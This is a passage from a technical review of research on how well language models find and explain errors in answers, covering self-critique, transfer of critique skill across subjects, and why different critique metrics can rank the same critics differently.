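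The researchers also counted how often a model succeeded at one task and failed at another on the same question. They argue that a person who can answer a question correctly should also be able to judge an answer to it. But models sometimes answered a question correctly, corrected a wrong answer to it, and still misjudged the answer they were shown. On many other questions, a model got only the verdict right. Guessing would produce both patterns. If a model answers half the questions correctly and guesses every verdict, it will get only the answer right on a quarter of the questions and only the verdict right on another quarter. Larger models were more consistent, as we'd expect if they guess less.

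### When models criticise their own answers

In *CriticBench*, some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model did, or better. UltraCM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to critique, judged GPT-4's answers almost as well as GPT-4 did. Since stronger models were generally better critics, these results suggest that models have particular difficulty with their own mistakes. A different model may not share the belief that caused the error.

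In RealCritic, Tang and colleagues measured how self-critique affected the final result. Each model answered a question, criticised its own answer and wrote a correction. A model that approved all its own answers would leave its score unchanged.

| Model | Average change | College maths | GPQA | MMLU science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | +3.3 | +24.0 | −23.1 | −28.0 |
| Mistral Large | −1.8 | 0.0 | −4.8 | −10.3 |
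| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.9 | 0.0 | −9.4 | −11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.3 | −2.8 | −10.5 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.6 | −1.1 | −10.0 | −17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | −5.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −35.6 |

Changes are in percentage points, and the average covers all eight subjects. Only o1-mini improved on average. The other five models lost points mainly on the two sets of science questions. On the remaining six subjects, their average change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.2, so self-critique had little effect there except on o1-mini.

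o1-mini's average gain depends on two subjects where its first answers had scored unusually low. Without them, its average change is a loss of about 2.9 points. On college maths, self-critique only brought it level with the other models. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it gained 19.4 points, but its first answers had scored 68.1%, against 87% to 94% for the others. If its first answers were often right but badly presented, the second attempt may have fixed the presentation. It did gain 5 to 13 points on each of the four other maths sets, so its improvement in maths may be real.

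Tang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jie Huang and colleagues as showing that models often struggle to correct themselves without external feedback. They also cite a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, in which checks by an independent reasoner significantly improved accuracy. The RealCritic results fit both studies, because the model acts on the critique without any outside confirmation.

This does not necessarily contradict the positive GC gaps that Saunders and colleagues found, because their procedure uses critiques only to choose between two answers the model wrote, not to revise them. A false critique of a right answer does no harm there unless a person accepts it and finds it more serious than the criticism of the other answer. In RealCritic, a false critique leads directly to a wrong correction.

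Luo and colleagues also used self-critique to choose among answers. In their method, self-check, the model criticises 64 of its own answers, discards those it judges wrong, and takes a majority vote among the rest. In the razor problem, PaLM-2-L gave the right answer, 25 cents, slightly less often than its most common wrong one, 75 cents. Suppose 30 of the 64 answers are 75 cents, 28 are 25 cents and 6 are something else, so that 75 would win without the critic. If the critic rejects half of the answers of 75 cents and a quarter of those of 25, 15 and 21 remain, and 25 wins. The critic can be wrong often and still help, provided that it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

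On school maths, self-check raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4 and from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues applied it only to questions where the vote was close, which saves computing power and is sensible because a few rejections can change those votes. They compared it with a vote among the same 64 answers, so self-check used more computation than the baseline. Using that extra computation to generate more answers might have helped as much, as in Mirzaei's comparisons.

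### Errors that models repair without saying so

Reasoning models can sometimes correct an error without criticising it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a line of faulty arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for each question in two sets of maths problems. They placed the line at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and checked whether the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer were each correct.

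In one example, the model's reasoning carried the error through to an answer of $20, but the model then gave the right final answer, $18. On school maths, three models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, silently repaired the error like this in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in less than 6%. On a harder set, they repaired it silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B, from another developer, corrected the error during its reasoning in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones, and repaired it silently in 20.1% and 10.8%.

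Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the answers by writing new problems in the same style, and the hidden repairs persisted. They also tested whether the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the final answer. In one test they hid the question, so that the model had only the reasoning to work from, and in another they made the final answer begin with a phrase referring back to the reasoning. The repairs persisted in both. Hiding the question may not entirely rule out a fresh solution, because the reasoning usually repeats the numbers a model would need.

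The same models rarely repaired their own errors. On unaltered questions, they reached a wrong conclusion and then gave a right final answer in at most 1.9% of cases. That figure understates the repair rate because it covers all questions, and the models' reasoning was usually right to begin with. They repaired about 5% to 11% of their wrong conclusions on school maths and 0% to 9% on the harder set, still far below the rate for inserted errors.

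The questions also differ, so these results don't establish that models are blind to their own errors. R1-32B's reasoning reached the right conclusion on 94.5% of the unaltered school problems, so most of the inserted errors were in problems it could solve. Its natural errors came from the other 5.5%. A cleaner test would save the model's own wrong reasoning on questions it usually gets right, and insert that instead of GPT-5's error.

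The researchers also looked for the repair in the models' internal activity, which they recorded as the models wrote their final answers to 1,000 training questions. They subtracted the average for ordinary runs from the average for runs with a hidden repair, and called the result a critique vector. Adding the vector to a model's activity made the model better at finding errors in other texts, and subtracting it made the model worse. With the vector added, the models located errors about 5% more accurately on ProcessBench, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 52% to 56% on the test of reasoning mistakes by Tyen and colleagues.

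One of these solutions claimed that 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. R1-32B checked the sum twice and approved it both times. With the vector added, it noticed that the total should be 29. The models received no new training, so they must already have had some unused ability to detect errors, which is the kind of ability a positive CD gap suggests. The vector could also have made the models more likely to object in general, because Qwen3-4B rejected more sound solutions too, but its overall score still rose.

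Hidden repair, where a model's reasoning contains no objection to an error but its reply is still correct, complicates any measurement that relies on what the model writes. In Li and colleagues' tests of faulty questions, reasoning models often noticed a flaw while reasoning but left it out of their reply. A tester who looked only for criticism in the reply would miss both kinds of detection. Phan and colleagues tested only four open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, and inserted simple arithmetic errors, so results may differ for larger models and subtler mistakes.

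## Whether critique ability transfers across domains

A developer may have good evidence that a critic finds errors in maths or code, and want to use it on medical or legal answers. Whether its skill "transfers" to another domain, or subject area, can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What a test of it needs |
|---|---|
| The critic does well in many domains | its score in each domain, next to the score for guessing and, if possible, an expert's score |
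| The best critic in one domain is the best in others | the same critics in every domain, with enough answers to tell them apart |
| Training in one domain helps in another | the same model before and after the training, tested in a domain that the training left out |

A model can critique well in several domains even if critique ability does not transfer between them. It may critique both code and medical answers well because its developer trained it on both. Its performance in the two domains would then not show whether training on code alone would have helped with medicine.

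### Guessing scores differ by domain

*CriticBench* reports the F1 of 15 general-purpose models separately for each of its five domains, with flawed answers as the target. The score for guessing depends on the share of flawed answers, w. If a critic flags half the answers at random, its precision is w and its recall is 50%, so its F1 is

w ÷ (w + 0.5).

If it flags every answer, its F1 is 2w ÷ (1 + w).

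| Domain | Flawed answers | F1 for guessing | F1 for flagging everything | Average of 15 models | GPT-4 | Second-best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.5% | 57.1% | 79.9% | 48.3% | 92.6% | Mixtral-8×7B, 72.4% |
| Common sense | 44.0% | 46.8% | 61.1% | 54.1% | 71.6% | Mistral-7B, 63.0% |
| Symbolic puzzles | 34.5% | 40.8% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 90.8% | GPT-3.5, 64.5% |
| Programming | 62.9% | 55.7% | 77.2% | 49.2% | 91.4% | GPT-3.5, 73.1% |
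| Simple algorithms | 34.0% | 40.5% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 63.5% | LLaMA-2-70B chat, 50.3% |

The models' average scores on maths, puzzles and programming were within 1.4 points of one another. Compared with guessing, puzzles were their best domain. The average was about 9 points above guessing on puzzles, but 9 points below it on maths and 6 points below it on programming. The researchers instead compared the models' F1 on puzzles with their accuracy at solving them, and concluded that models criticise symbolic puzzles poorly because the F1 was far lower.

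GPT-4 did worst on simple algorithms, both in raw score and in its margin over guessing. Its margin over a critic that flags everything was slightly smaller on common sense (10 points) than on simple algorithms (13 points).

Correcting for chance does not remove differences in difficulty between test sets. A critic may score higher on maths than on medicine only because the tester chose school maths and specialist medicine. Having experts critique the same answers helps, since their scores show how hard each set is for a person who knows the subject.

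### The order of critics changes

GPT-4 ranked first in all five domains of *CriticBench*, but the ranking of the other models changed a great deal between domains. Mistral-7B was second on common sense and tenth on simple algorithms. GPT-3.5 was second on programming and eleventh on common sense.

A rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, summarises these changes. Calculated from the 15 models' scores, it is 0.76 between maths and programming, 0.33 between maths and common sense, and 0.12 between programming and common sense. For these models, the ranking on programming is therefore a very poor guide to the ranking on common sense.

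Part of the change in rankings may come from how readily each model objects. On common sense, only GPT-4 and Mistral-7B beat a critic that flags every answer, so a model could rank fairly high just by flagging many answers. On simple algorithms, Vicuna-7B's F1 was 2.0%, the score a critic would get by flagging two of the 282 answers and being right about one. These models are several generations old, and current ones may perform more evenly across subjects.

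### Language tasks, maths and code

Lan and colleagues cover more everyday uses, such as translation and chat. The table gives averages over the models they tested. The first column of scores is GPT-4's mark out of 10 for written critiques of single answers. The second is the correlation, on a scale from −100 to 100, between the marks that critics and people gave the answers. The third is how often a critic chose the better of two answers in both orders of presentation.

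| Task | Written critique | Agreement with people's marks | Right choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.43 | 31.1 | 18.3% |
| Chat | 5.09 | 20.6 | 32.6% |
| Question answering | 5.20 | 30.8 | 27.7% |
| Summarisation | 4.76 | 28.9 | 37.1% |
| Harmlessness | 5.12 | 25.0 | 19.4% |
| Maths in words | 3.55 | 22.6 | 12.4% |
| Maths as a program | 3.35 | 27.8 | 15.0% |
| Coding, with execution results | 3.07 | 13.4 | 7.7% |
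| Coding, without execution results | 2.77 | 10.4 | 10.3% |

Written critiques scored lowest on code without execution results, and they scored lower on all four maths and coding tasks than on any of the five language tasks. Lan and colleagues conclude that maths and coding are harder to criticise. The reference critiques may account for some of the gap, because GPT-4 had the correct solution when it drafted them for maths and coding. A critic then had to match these references without having the solution.

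Chance level in the last column is 25%, because a critic that picked at random each time would be right in both orders that often. The average for maths and coding is lower, at 11.4%, probably because many critics favour whichever answer comes first or last. These scores therefore reflect a critic's habits as well as its knowledge of the subject.

Self-critique also had different effects in the two groups. On the language tasks, GPT-4 gave the models' revisions an average mark of 5.48 with self-critique and 5.16 without any critique. On maths and coding, 13.0% of the revisions were correct with self-critique and 14.4% without. Critiques that human annotators had checked raised these results to 7.12 and 43.7%. The models could therefore use a good critique in both groups, but could write a useful one only for language tasks.

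### Errors that experts marked in five subjects

None of these comparisons includes experts' scores on the same answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) does for most of its subjects. It covers medicine, maths, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with formal rules of grammar, and includes a small set on law. The researchers obtained the flaws in different ways:

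- For medicine, they chose exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and clinicians explained what was wrong with its answers. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.
- For science, specialists, most of them with doctorates, wrote or edited misleading solutions to graduate-level questions so that a non-expert with internet access would probably believe them.
- For maths and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked it by hand.
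- For coding, GPT-4 inserted a bug into a correct program. The researchers kept programs whose bug GPT-4 then failed to notice.
- For law, surgery and Lojban, experts went through model-written arguments sentence by sentence. A sentence counted as flawed only if at least two experts objected to it.

Recchia and colleagues' 2026 edition of *FindTheFlaws* tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model gave a verdict and explained the flaw, and a Claude Sonnet model judged whether the explanation matched the expert's. The table gives the best model's score in each set.

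| Set | Verdict F1, best model | Verdict F1, baseline | Names the flaw, best model | Names the flaw, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 93.7% | 54.8% | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Science | 79.9% | – | 69.1% | 78.5% |
| Maths | 87.2% | – | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| Programs | 98.1% | 98.4% | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 97.0% | 89.0% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments with the right verdict for a wrong reason | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |
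| Law | 90.1% | 90.7% | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 90.3% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 93.6% | 94.0% | 81.9% | 84.6% |

Human experts provided the baselines, except in science and maths, where o3 received both the correct and the flawed solution and described the first error.

Verdict F1 in this study counts sound answers as the positive class, the reverse of *CriticBench*, so a critic that approves everything can score well when most answers are sound. The best verdict scores on medicine and surgery are almost identical, at 93.7% and 93.6%. The medical result is much more impressive, because approving everything would score 44% on the medical set, where 62 of 222 answers are sound, and 81% on the surgical set, where 1,245 of 1,813 sentences are.

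Coding had both the highest and the lowest scores, depending on the task. Models did best at judging programs, with an F1 of 98.1%. They scored lowest, at 40.1%, when criticising arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. Experts scored only 26.4% on that task, so it may include many cases where competent people would disagree about the main fault. Among ordinary solutions, flaws were hardest to name in science.

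The expert baseline for medicine looks too low to represent what doctors can do. It comes from a single clinician, while the reference answers combine several opinions. The researchers suggest that some disagreements may arise because most of the clinicians trained in Britain and the exam is American. The exam questions have also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the answers.

In the 2025 edition, Lojban was the only subject in which every model did clearly worse than the experts. A year later, o3 matched the experts at naming flaws (86.6% against 86.7%), while the other models still lagged. So a subject can stop being hard for critics within one generation of models.

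The ranking of critics also changed between subjects here. o3 led in medicine, science and coding. In law, the Claude models were strong at explaining flaws, and o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly. The law set has only 40 arguments, so its scores are uncertain. Recchia and colleagues also found that o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 swapped places between coding and science when the critics had to name the flaw.

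A Claude grader could favour explanations written in a style similar to its own. That would help Claude critics in every subject, so it can't easily explain a ranking of critics that changes between subjects.

### Conceptual errors in research texts

A label such as "science" can cover very different reviewing tasks. The science questions in *FindTheFlaws* have worked solutions, and the critic has to find the first wrong step. *SciReview* (2026) uses longer, more realistic research texts written by experts. A specialist in each field inserted a small set of conceptual errors and explained them. The errors had to be plausible in context and important to the argument. The rules excluded errors that a reader could find by looking up a fact and errors that made the text contradict itself. The researchers then used several leading models to sort the errors into easier and harder groups.

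GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the texts. No model had more than one item on which it found all the errors and made no mistakes. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%, but its score fell to 10% under a rule that disqualified any review with a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under that rule, and the experts rated its reviews best overall.

These averages combine all the research fields, so they don't show which field is hardest. They also can't be compared with the 69.1% in *FindTheFlaws* or with the scores from *FLAWS*, the set of altered machine-learning papers, because the texts, the number of errors and the penalty for false alarms all differ. In DeltaBench, critics did much better on calculation errors than on strategy errors, so two domains may appear to differ in difficulty only because one set has more errors of an easier type.

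### A critic trained on code reviews other work

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether training transfers across domains when they had CriticGPT check ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". CriticGPT had trained on critiques of code, and most of these tasks did not involve code. Reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the answers it flagged. Second raters who saw no critiques similarly marked down 6% of "flawless" answers.

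The critic chose which answers the first group of reviewers saw, so the fourfold difference doesn't mean that critiques let people find four times as many flaws.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 "flawless" answers have a serious flaw, and unaided raters notice 60 of them, or 6% of all the answers. If the critic flags 250 answers and reviewers confirm a serious flaw in 60 of those, the rate is 24%, but people have found no more flaws than before, although they reviewed 750 fewer answers. If the critic flags 500 answers and reviewers confirm 120, the rate is still 24%, but people have found twice as many flaws. We need to know the share of answers flagged to tell which case is closer to the truth.

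Some of the 24% may also be sound answers that reviewers marked down because of a false critique. A third group of raters who review the flagged answers without seeing the critiques would help. If they marked down 15%, about 9 of the 18 points between 6% and 24% would come from the critic's choice of answers, and the other 9 from reading the critique.

Even if every reported flaw is real, the experiment shows only that a critic trained on code can find flaws elsewhere, not that the training on code gave it this ability. CriticGPT started as a GPT-4 model already trained on many subjects. The reward model that guided its training was also trained on general ChatGPT ratings, so the training was not purely about code. A test of transfer would run a critic without this training on the same answers, and report results for code and other tasks separately.

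McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison within programming. Training CriticGPT mainly on planted bugs helped it with natural ones but also taught it to leave out some types of error. If a critic leaves out errors when it moves from one kind of Python bug to another, it may well leave out more when it moves from Python to medicine.

A related experiment compares critics trained on GPT-4's critiques with ordinary models on the 15 datasets of *CriticBench*. Two of the trained critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, each with 13 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 65.3% and 61.1%. LLaMA-2-13B's chat version scored 42.9% when given a comparable instruction to analyse the answer first. A critic that flagged everything would score about 68%, so the training may mostly have made the critics more willing to object, rather than better at judging answers across many subjects.

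The results from Lan and colleagues also suggest caution. They compared three critics built on Llama-2-13B with that model's chat version, which scored 3.70 for written critiques and 30.6 for agreement with people's marks. Auto-J beat it on both scores (4.21 and 36.1), UltraCM beat it only on written critiques (4.12 and 21.5), and TigerScore was worse on both (3.31 and 17.9). These scores are averages over all nine tasks, so they don't show whether the critics did better on subjects that resemble their training data.

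### Subject knowledge or skill at finding errors

A critic that fails in a new subject may not know enough about it or may be poor at checking work in general. Lan and colleagues favour the first explanation for translation, which was the hardest language task to correct and which they say requires professional knowledge. Luo and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since self-critique improved with model size on arithmetic but not on common misconceptions.

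*FindTheFlaws* allows a rough estimate of how much knowledge matters. In science, the best critic working alone identified the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions, and o3 did so in 78.5% when it could also read the correct solution. In maths, the figures were 87.4% and 90.5%. Supplying the correct solution gained about 9 points in science and 3 in maths, but the confidence intervals overlap in both subjects. Even with the solution, o3 missed 21.5% of the errors in science. Some of those misses may be disagreements about which step is the first wrong one or mistakes by the grader, but the rest can't be due to not knowing the answer.

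*CriticBench* reports a clearer case of a model that can solve tasks but judges answers to them badly. GPT-3.5 solved 90.4% of the simple algorithm tasks, but its F1 for verdicts was 46.2%, about 6 points above guessing. One of these tasks is to repeat "all cars eat gas" four times and drop the words that start with a vowel on the odd repetitions. Checking an answer means going through it word by word, and a critic that doesn't will probably approve a wrong one. In maths, by contrast, GPT-4 solved 69.0% of the problems and had an F1 of 92.6%. Accuracy and F1 are different scales, so the comparison is rough.

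Neither lack of knowledge nor carelessness is likely to explain missed errors in every subject. Giving a critic a textbook or the correct solution could help when it lacks knowledge, while training it to check each step could help when it is careless. Maths is the natural place for such training because researchers have already collected 800,000 human labels for single steps of maths solutions. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues called it an open question whether a model trained this way would get better at finding errors in medicine, law, language or biology, where reasoning is less orderly and errors are less clear-cut. They offer *FindTheFlaws* as a way to test this.

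Such a test needs three scores in the new subject: from the model before training (U), from the same model trained on maths (M), and from the same model trained on the new subject (S). The share of the possible gain that carries over is then

(M − U) ÷ (S − U).

Suppose an untrained model identifies 40% of the flaws in medical answers, a model trained to critique maths identifies 46%, and one trained to critique medicine identifies 60%. The gain from maths training is then 6 points, or 30% of the 20-point gain from medical training. All three critics should also review sound medical answers. If the maths-trained critic flags more of those than the untrained model does, some or all of its 6-point gain may come from objecting more often.

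## Where the measures disagree about the same critic

A critic that objects more often can score higher on one measure and lower on another, so the choice of measure can decide which of two critics looks better. Suppose critics A and B read the same 100 flawed answers. A flags 90 and names the real flaw in 45, while B flags 60 and names the real flaw in 55.

Two revisers then work from the critiques. The first reads only the verdict. Whenever it is "flawed", this reviser solves the problem again and gets it right 40% of the time. The second follows the critique, and repairs 80% of the answers whose real flaw the critique names and none of the others.

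| Score on 100 flawed answers | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Real flaw named | 45 | 55 |
| Share of flags that name the real flaw | 50% | 92% |
| Repaired by the reviser that starts again | 36 | 24 |
| Repaired by the reviser that follows the critique | 36 | 44 |

A scores higher on verdicts and with the reviser that starts again, while B scores higher on root-cause match and with the reviser that follows the critique. Most real revisers probably do some of both. If a reviser repairs a share r of the answers whose flaw the critique names and a share s of those the critic flags for a wrong reason, A leads to 45r + 45s repairs and B to 55r + 5s. A therefore leads to more repairs when s is more than a quarter of r. If r is 80%, for example, A is better when the reviser repairs more than 20% of the wrongly explained answers.

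The grader's strictness can also change which critic ranks higher. Critic A flagged 45 answers without naming the real flaw, and critic B did so for 5, so a lenient grader that wrongly credited more than a quarter of these critiques from each critic would put A ahead on root-cause match. Strong graders differ in strictness. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at checking AI agents' work against lists of requirements. Their overall scores were similar, but their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

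Including sound answers in the test can reverse the ranking of the two critics again. Suppose a reviser repairs 80% of the flawed answers whose flaw the critique names and 40% of the other flawed answers that the critic flags. It makes 54 repairs with critic A and 46 with critic B. Suppose the test also includes 100 sound answers, of which A flags 50 and B flags 5, and the reviser breaks 30% of the flagged sound answers. A's net gain then falls to 39 and B's to about 44.

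### Chance, a faulty measure or different skills

Measures can disagree because of chance, a fault in one of them or a real difference in skill. With 100 answers, A's lead of 30 flags is about five times its standard error, but B's lead of 10 named flaws is only 1.4 times its standard error. B's lead could easily be luck, and at the same rate it would take about 200 answers to reach two standard errors.

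A tester can check for a faulty measure by working out what a critic with no skill would score. For example, a critic that flagged all 100 answers without reading them would beat both A and B on verdicts. Another warning sign is conflicting scores for the same property. On critiques of photographs, for instance, some similarity scores were higher for models than for people, and others were not. If the critics' ranking still depends on the measure after these checks, A is probably better at noticing flaws and B at explaining them.

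### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Tang and colleagues measured how often a right verdict comes with a poor critique. Their audit covers critiques by one model, Qwen2.5-72B, on 100 competition maths problems. People rated the critiques as high or low quality.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Wrong verdict | 14.6% | 4.1% |

Of the critiques that verdict-scoring would credit, 32% are low-quality (26.0 ÷ 81.3). A tester can use this figure to judge how far to trust a credited critique. The paper reports in its prose that about 30% of low-quality critiques are misclassified, but by its own table that figure should be 86% (26.0 ÷ 30.1), which means verdict-scoring would credit about six in seven low-quality critiques.

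The audit counted a critique with a wrong verdict as high quality unless it contradicted itself, which is why 78% of critiques with wrong verdicts passed, compared with 68% of those with right verdicts. The 32% failure rate among critiques with right verdicts does not depend on this rule, but it comes from only about 80 critiques, so the true rate for this critic could be 10 points higher or lower.

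The problem here is using verdicts to measure critiques. The audit covers only one critic, so it can't show that verdicts rank critics wrongly. If a third of every critic's correct verdicts had poor reasons, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only when that share differs enough between critics, as it does between A (50%) and B (8%). In Task Verification Bench, the root-cause rule lowered recall by up to 54 points, so the share can be large.

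Grading a critique on its reasons instead of its verdict adds a source of error, because the grader can misjudge the reasons. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that look for security holes in code, tests its grader by inserting known errors into sound reasoning and checking whether the grader catches them. A tester who mixes false critiques with real ones could make the false ones the same way, by taking a critique that names the real flaw and changing only the reason it gives.

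### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Tyen and colleagues separate finding a mistake from repairing it. PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, worked step by step through 2,186 problems of five kinds, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most solutions of the fifth kind. Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.87% of the time.

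The researchers also treated any reported mistake as a verdict that the final answer was wrong, and scored those verdicts. When the models checked the swapping puzzles one step at a time, the two scores ranked two critics in opposite orders.

| Critic | Verdict score (F1) | First wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.6 | 1.7% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 48.8 | 28.0% |

The verdict F1 here is a weighted average of one F1 for wrong answers and one for right answers. Since 85% of the answers were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would score 78. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored almost exactly that and located only 5 mistakes in 300 solutions, so it probably rejected nearly everything. The gap between its verdict and location results is far too large for chance, and the verdict F1 is the faulty measure. Unicorn checked its own solutions, which the researchers expected to bias its results.

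The same conflict can occur with a single model. On logic puzzles, GPT-4-Turbo had a verdict score of 86.5 when it read the whole solution at once and 81.8 when it checked each step. But it located 21.3% of the mistakes the first way and 75.0% the second. A tester who chose the prompt with the higher verdict score would pick the one that was much worse at finding mistakes.

Faulty reasoning can end in a right answer, as the experts who labelled ProcessBench also found, so critics can lower their verdict score by finding real mistakes. In one word-sorting example, the model drops "hypochlorite" from its list halfway through, but its final list includes the word and is correct. On the logic puzzles, 294 of the 300 solutions contained a mistake but only 255 had a wrong answer, so at least 39 right answers came from faulty reasoning. A critic that found every mistake would reject those answers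 too, and its verdict score would be at most about 82.5, below GPT-4-Turbo's 86.5.

To test repair separately, the researchers used the marked locations of the mistakes. For each solution with a mistake, they kept the earlier steps and had Unicorn rewrite the wrong step, trying up to eight times to get a different one. Unicorn then finished the solution. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step.

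| Result, range over the five tasks | From the marked mistake | From a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 18% to 44% | 5% to 22% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 0% to 11% | 7% to 16% |

The random restarts show that, on four of the five tasks, roughly half of the repairs came from trying again and the rest from knowing where the mistake was. Locating and repairing mistakes therefore look like different skills, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other. But Unicorn never read a critique, and nobody told it that it had made a mistake, so the experiment measures how much a correct location helps, not how well a model acts on an explanation.

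A separate simulation mixed correct locations with wrong ones. On most tasks, gains outweighed losses once about 60 to 70% of the locations were right, and GPT-4's accuracy was below that. Even perfect locations can hurt a strong author. On the swapping puzzles, the researchers calculate that perfect locations would raise one author's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. The harm is uncertain because it was estimated from only 45 right answers per task, 3 of which became wrong on these puzzles.

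These models are from 2023. Reasoning models have since earned near-perfect scores on some of the same tasks, so locating errors may no longer be the weak point for the best critics on puzzles like these.

### Errors that are hard to notice but easy to repair

The kind of error can also make a critique score and a revision score disagree. Lan and colleagues had annotators sort the errors in their benchmark into three kinds:

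- Obvious errors are easy to criticise and to correct, like a clearly misused word in a translation.
- Complex errors are hard to correct, whether or not they are easy to criticise, like a broken step of logic.
- Subtle errors are hard to criticise but usually easier to correct than complex ones, like a slight misunderstanding of what a user meant.

These are definitions, so the evidence that subtle errors are harder to criticise has to come from the models' scores, which the researchers break down by answer quality.

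| Quality of the answer | Complex errors | Subtle errors | Mark for written critiques (out of 10) | Maths and code answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.5% | 8.9% | 5.14 | 46.0% |
| Medium | 45.5% | 25.0% | 4.76 | 40.6% |
| High | 31.7% | 47.9% | 4.66 | 45.2% |

The models' critiques got worse as the answers got better, but their corrections were worst on medium-quality answers, which had the most complex errors. The models wrote their corrections using critiques that annotators had checked, so the correction scores don't depend on whether a model could find the errors.

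If we assume that only the mix of errors affects the averages, we can roughly estimate scores for each kind of error. Written critiques would score about 5.4 on obvious errors, 4.6 on complex ones and 4.4 on subtle ones, and the correction rates would be 49%, 27% and 56%. These estimates are fragile because they use three averages to find three unknowns, and because the mix of errors covers all nine subjects while the correction rates cover only maths and coding. Changing one of the correction averages by 2 points moves the estimated correction rates by up to 8 points, but subtle errors remain easier to correct than complex ones.

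The difference between 4.6 and 4.4 could be noise, but the difference in correction rates probably reflects two separate skills. The difference in correction rates could affect a comparison of critics. If one critic finds 20 complex errors and another finds 20 subtle ones, they have the same recall, but at these rates their critiques would lead to about 5 and 11 repairs, respectively.

### Fewer false claims or more real flaws

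McAleese and colleagues trained a version of CriticGPT with reinforcement learning alone, without their search procedure. It missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but on natural bugs it was more precise and could be less comprehensive. They think this was because it was more conservative about what it reported and had received less training than ChatGPT, which would mean that neither score is wrong. The two measures no longer disagreed when the researchers compared the critic with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

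Another result from the same study looks like noise. Compared with reviews by unaided contractors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews 62.8% of the time and reviews by contractors working with CriticGPT 60.4% of the time. CriticGPT alone therefore scored higher than the teams, although the teams invented fewer flaws and were about as comprehensive. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 2.4-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error, which is about 3.3 points if the two are independent.

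Verdicts and critiques also disagreed about individual programs. McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases where their largest model for detecting tampered code was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of them, which suggests that a critic can find flaws that a model trained only to give verdicts misses. However, choosing the verdict model's worst cases favors the critics. A fair test would also count how often the verdict model was right about programs where the critics missed the bug.

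A critic that found bugs did not necessarily help reviewers either, since critiques made no significant difference when contractors had to choose the correct program from a pair.

### Better verdicts without better revisions

Training can widen the gap between a critic's ability to judge an answer and its ability to help improve it. *RefCritic* (2025) trained critics to imitate examples that contained a verdict and suggestions for revision. These critics judged solutions much more accurately than models judged their own. But when the models that wrote the solutions revised them using these critiques, the gains were minimal and sometimes smaller than with self-critique. *RefCritic* concludes that imitation taught the critics to give verdicts but not useful advice.

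*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) suggests that such critiques may lack specific advice. People compared critiques from several models and gave their main reason for preferring one. Critics trained on pairs of critiques that a language model had ranked often wrote more thorough analysis, but their suggestions tended to be vague. A grader that rewards thoroughness would rate these critiques highly, even though they would give a reviser little to act on. Grading critiques and testing the revisions they lead to therefore measure different skills, and a tester who cares about revisions has to test them directly.

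Revision scores also depend on the reviser, as Kim and colleagues found on writing tasks. In the benchmark by Lan and colleagues, critiques by InternLM2-20B averaged 6.85 on language tasks and those by Llama-2-70B averaged 5.63. When Llama-2-70B revised, InternLM2-20B's critiques raised the average mark from 5.54 to 6.32. When InternLM2-20B revised, they raised it only from 5.71 to 5.80, possibly because the critiques were its own and added little new information. With InternLM2-20B as the only reviser, the two critics would have seemed about equally useful.

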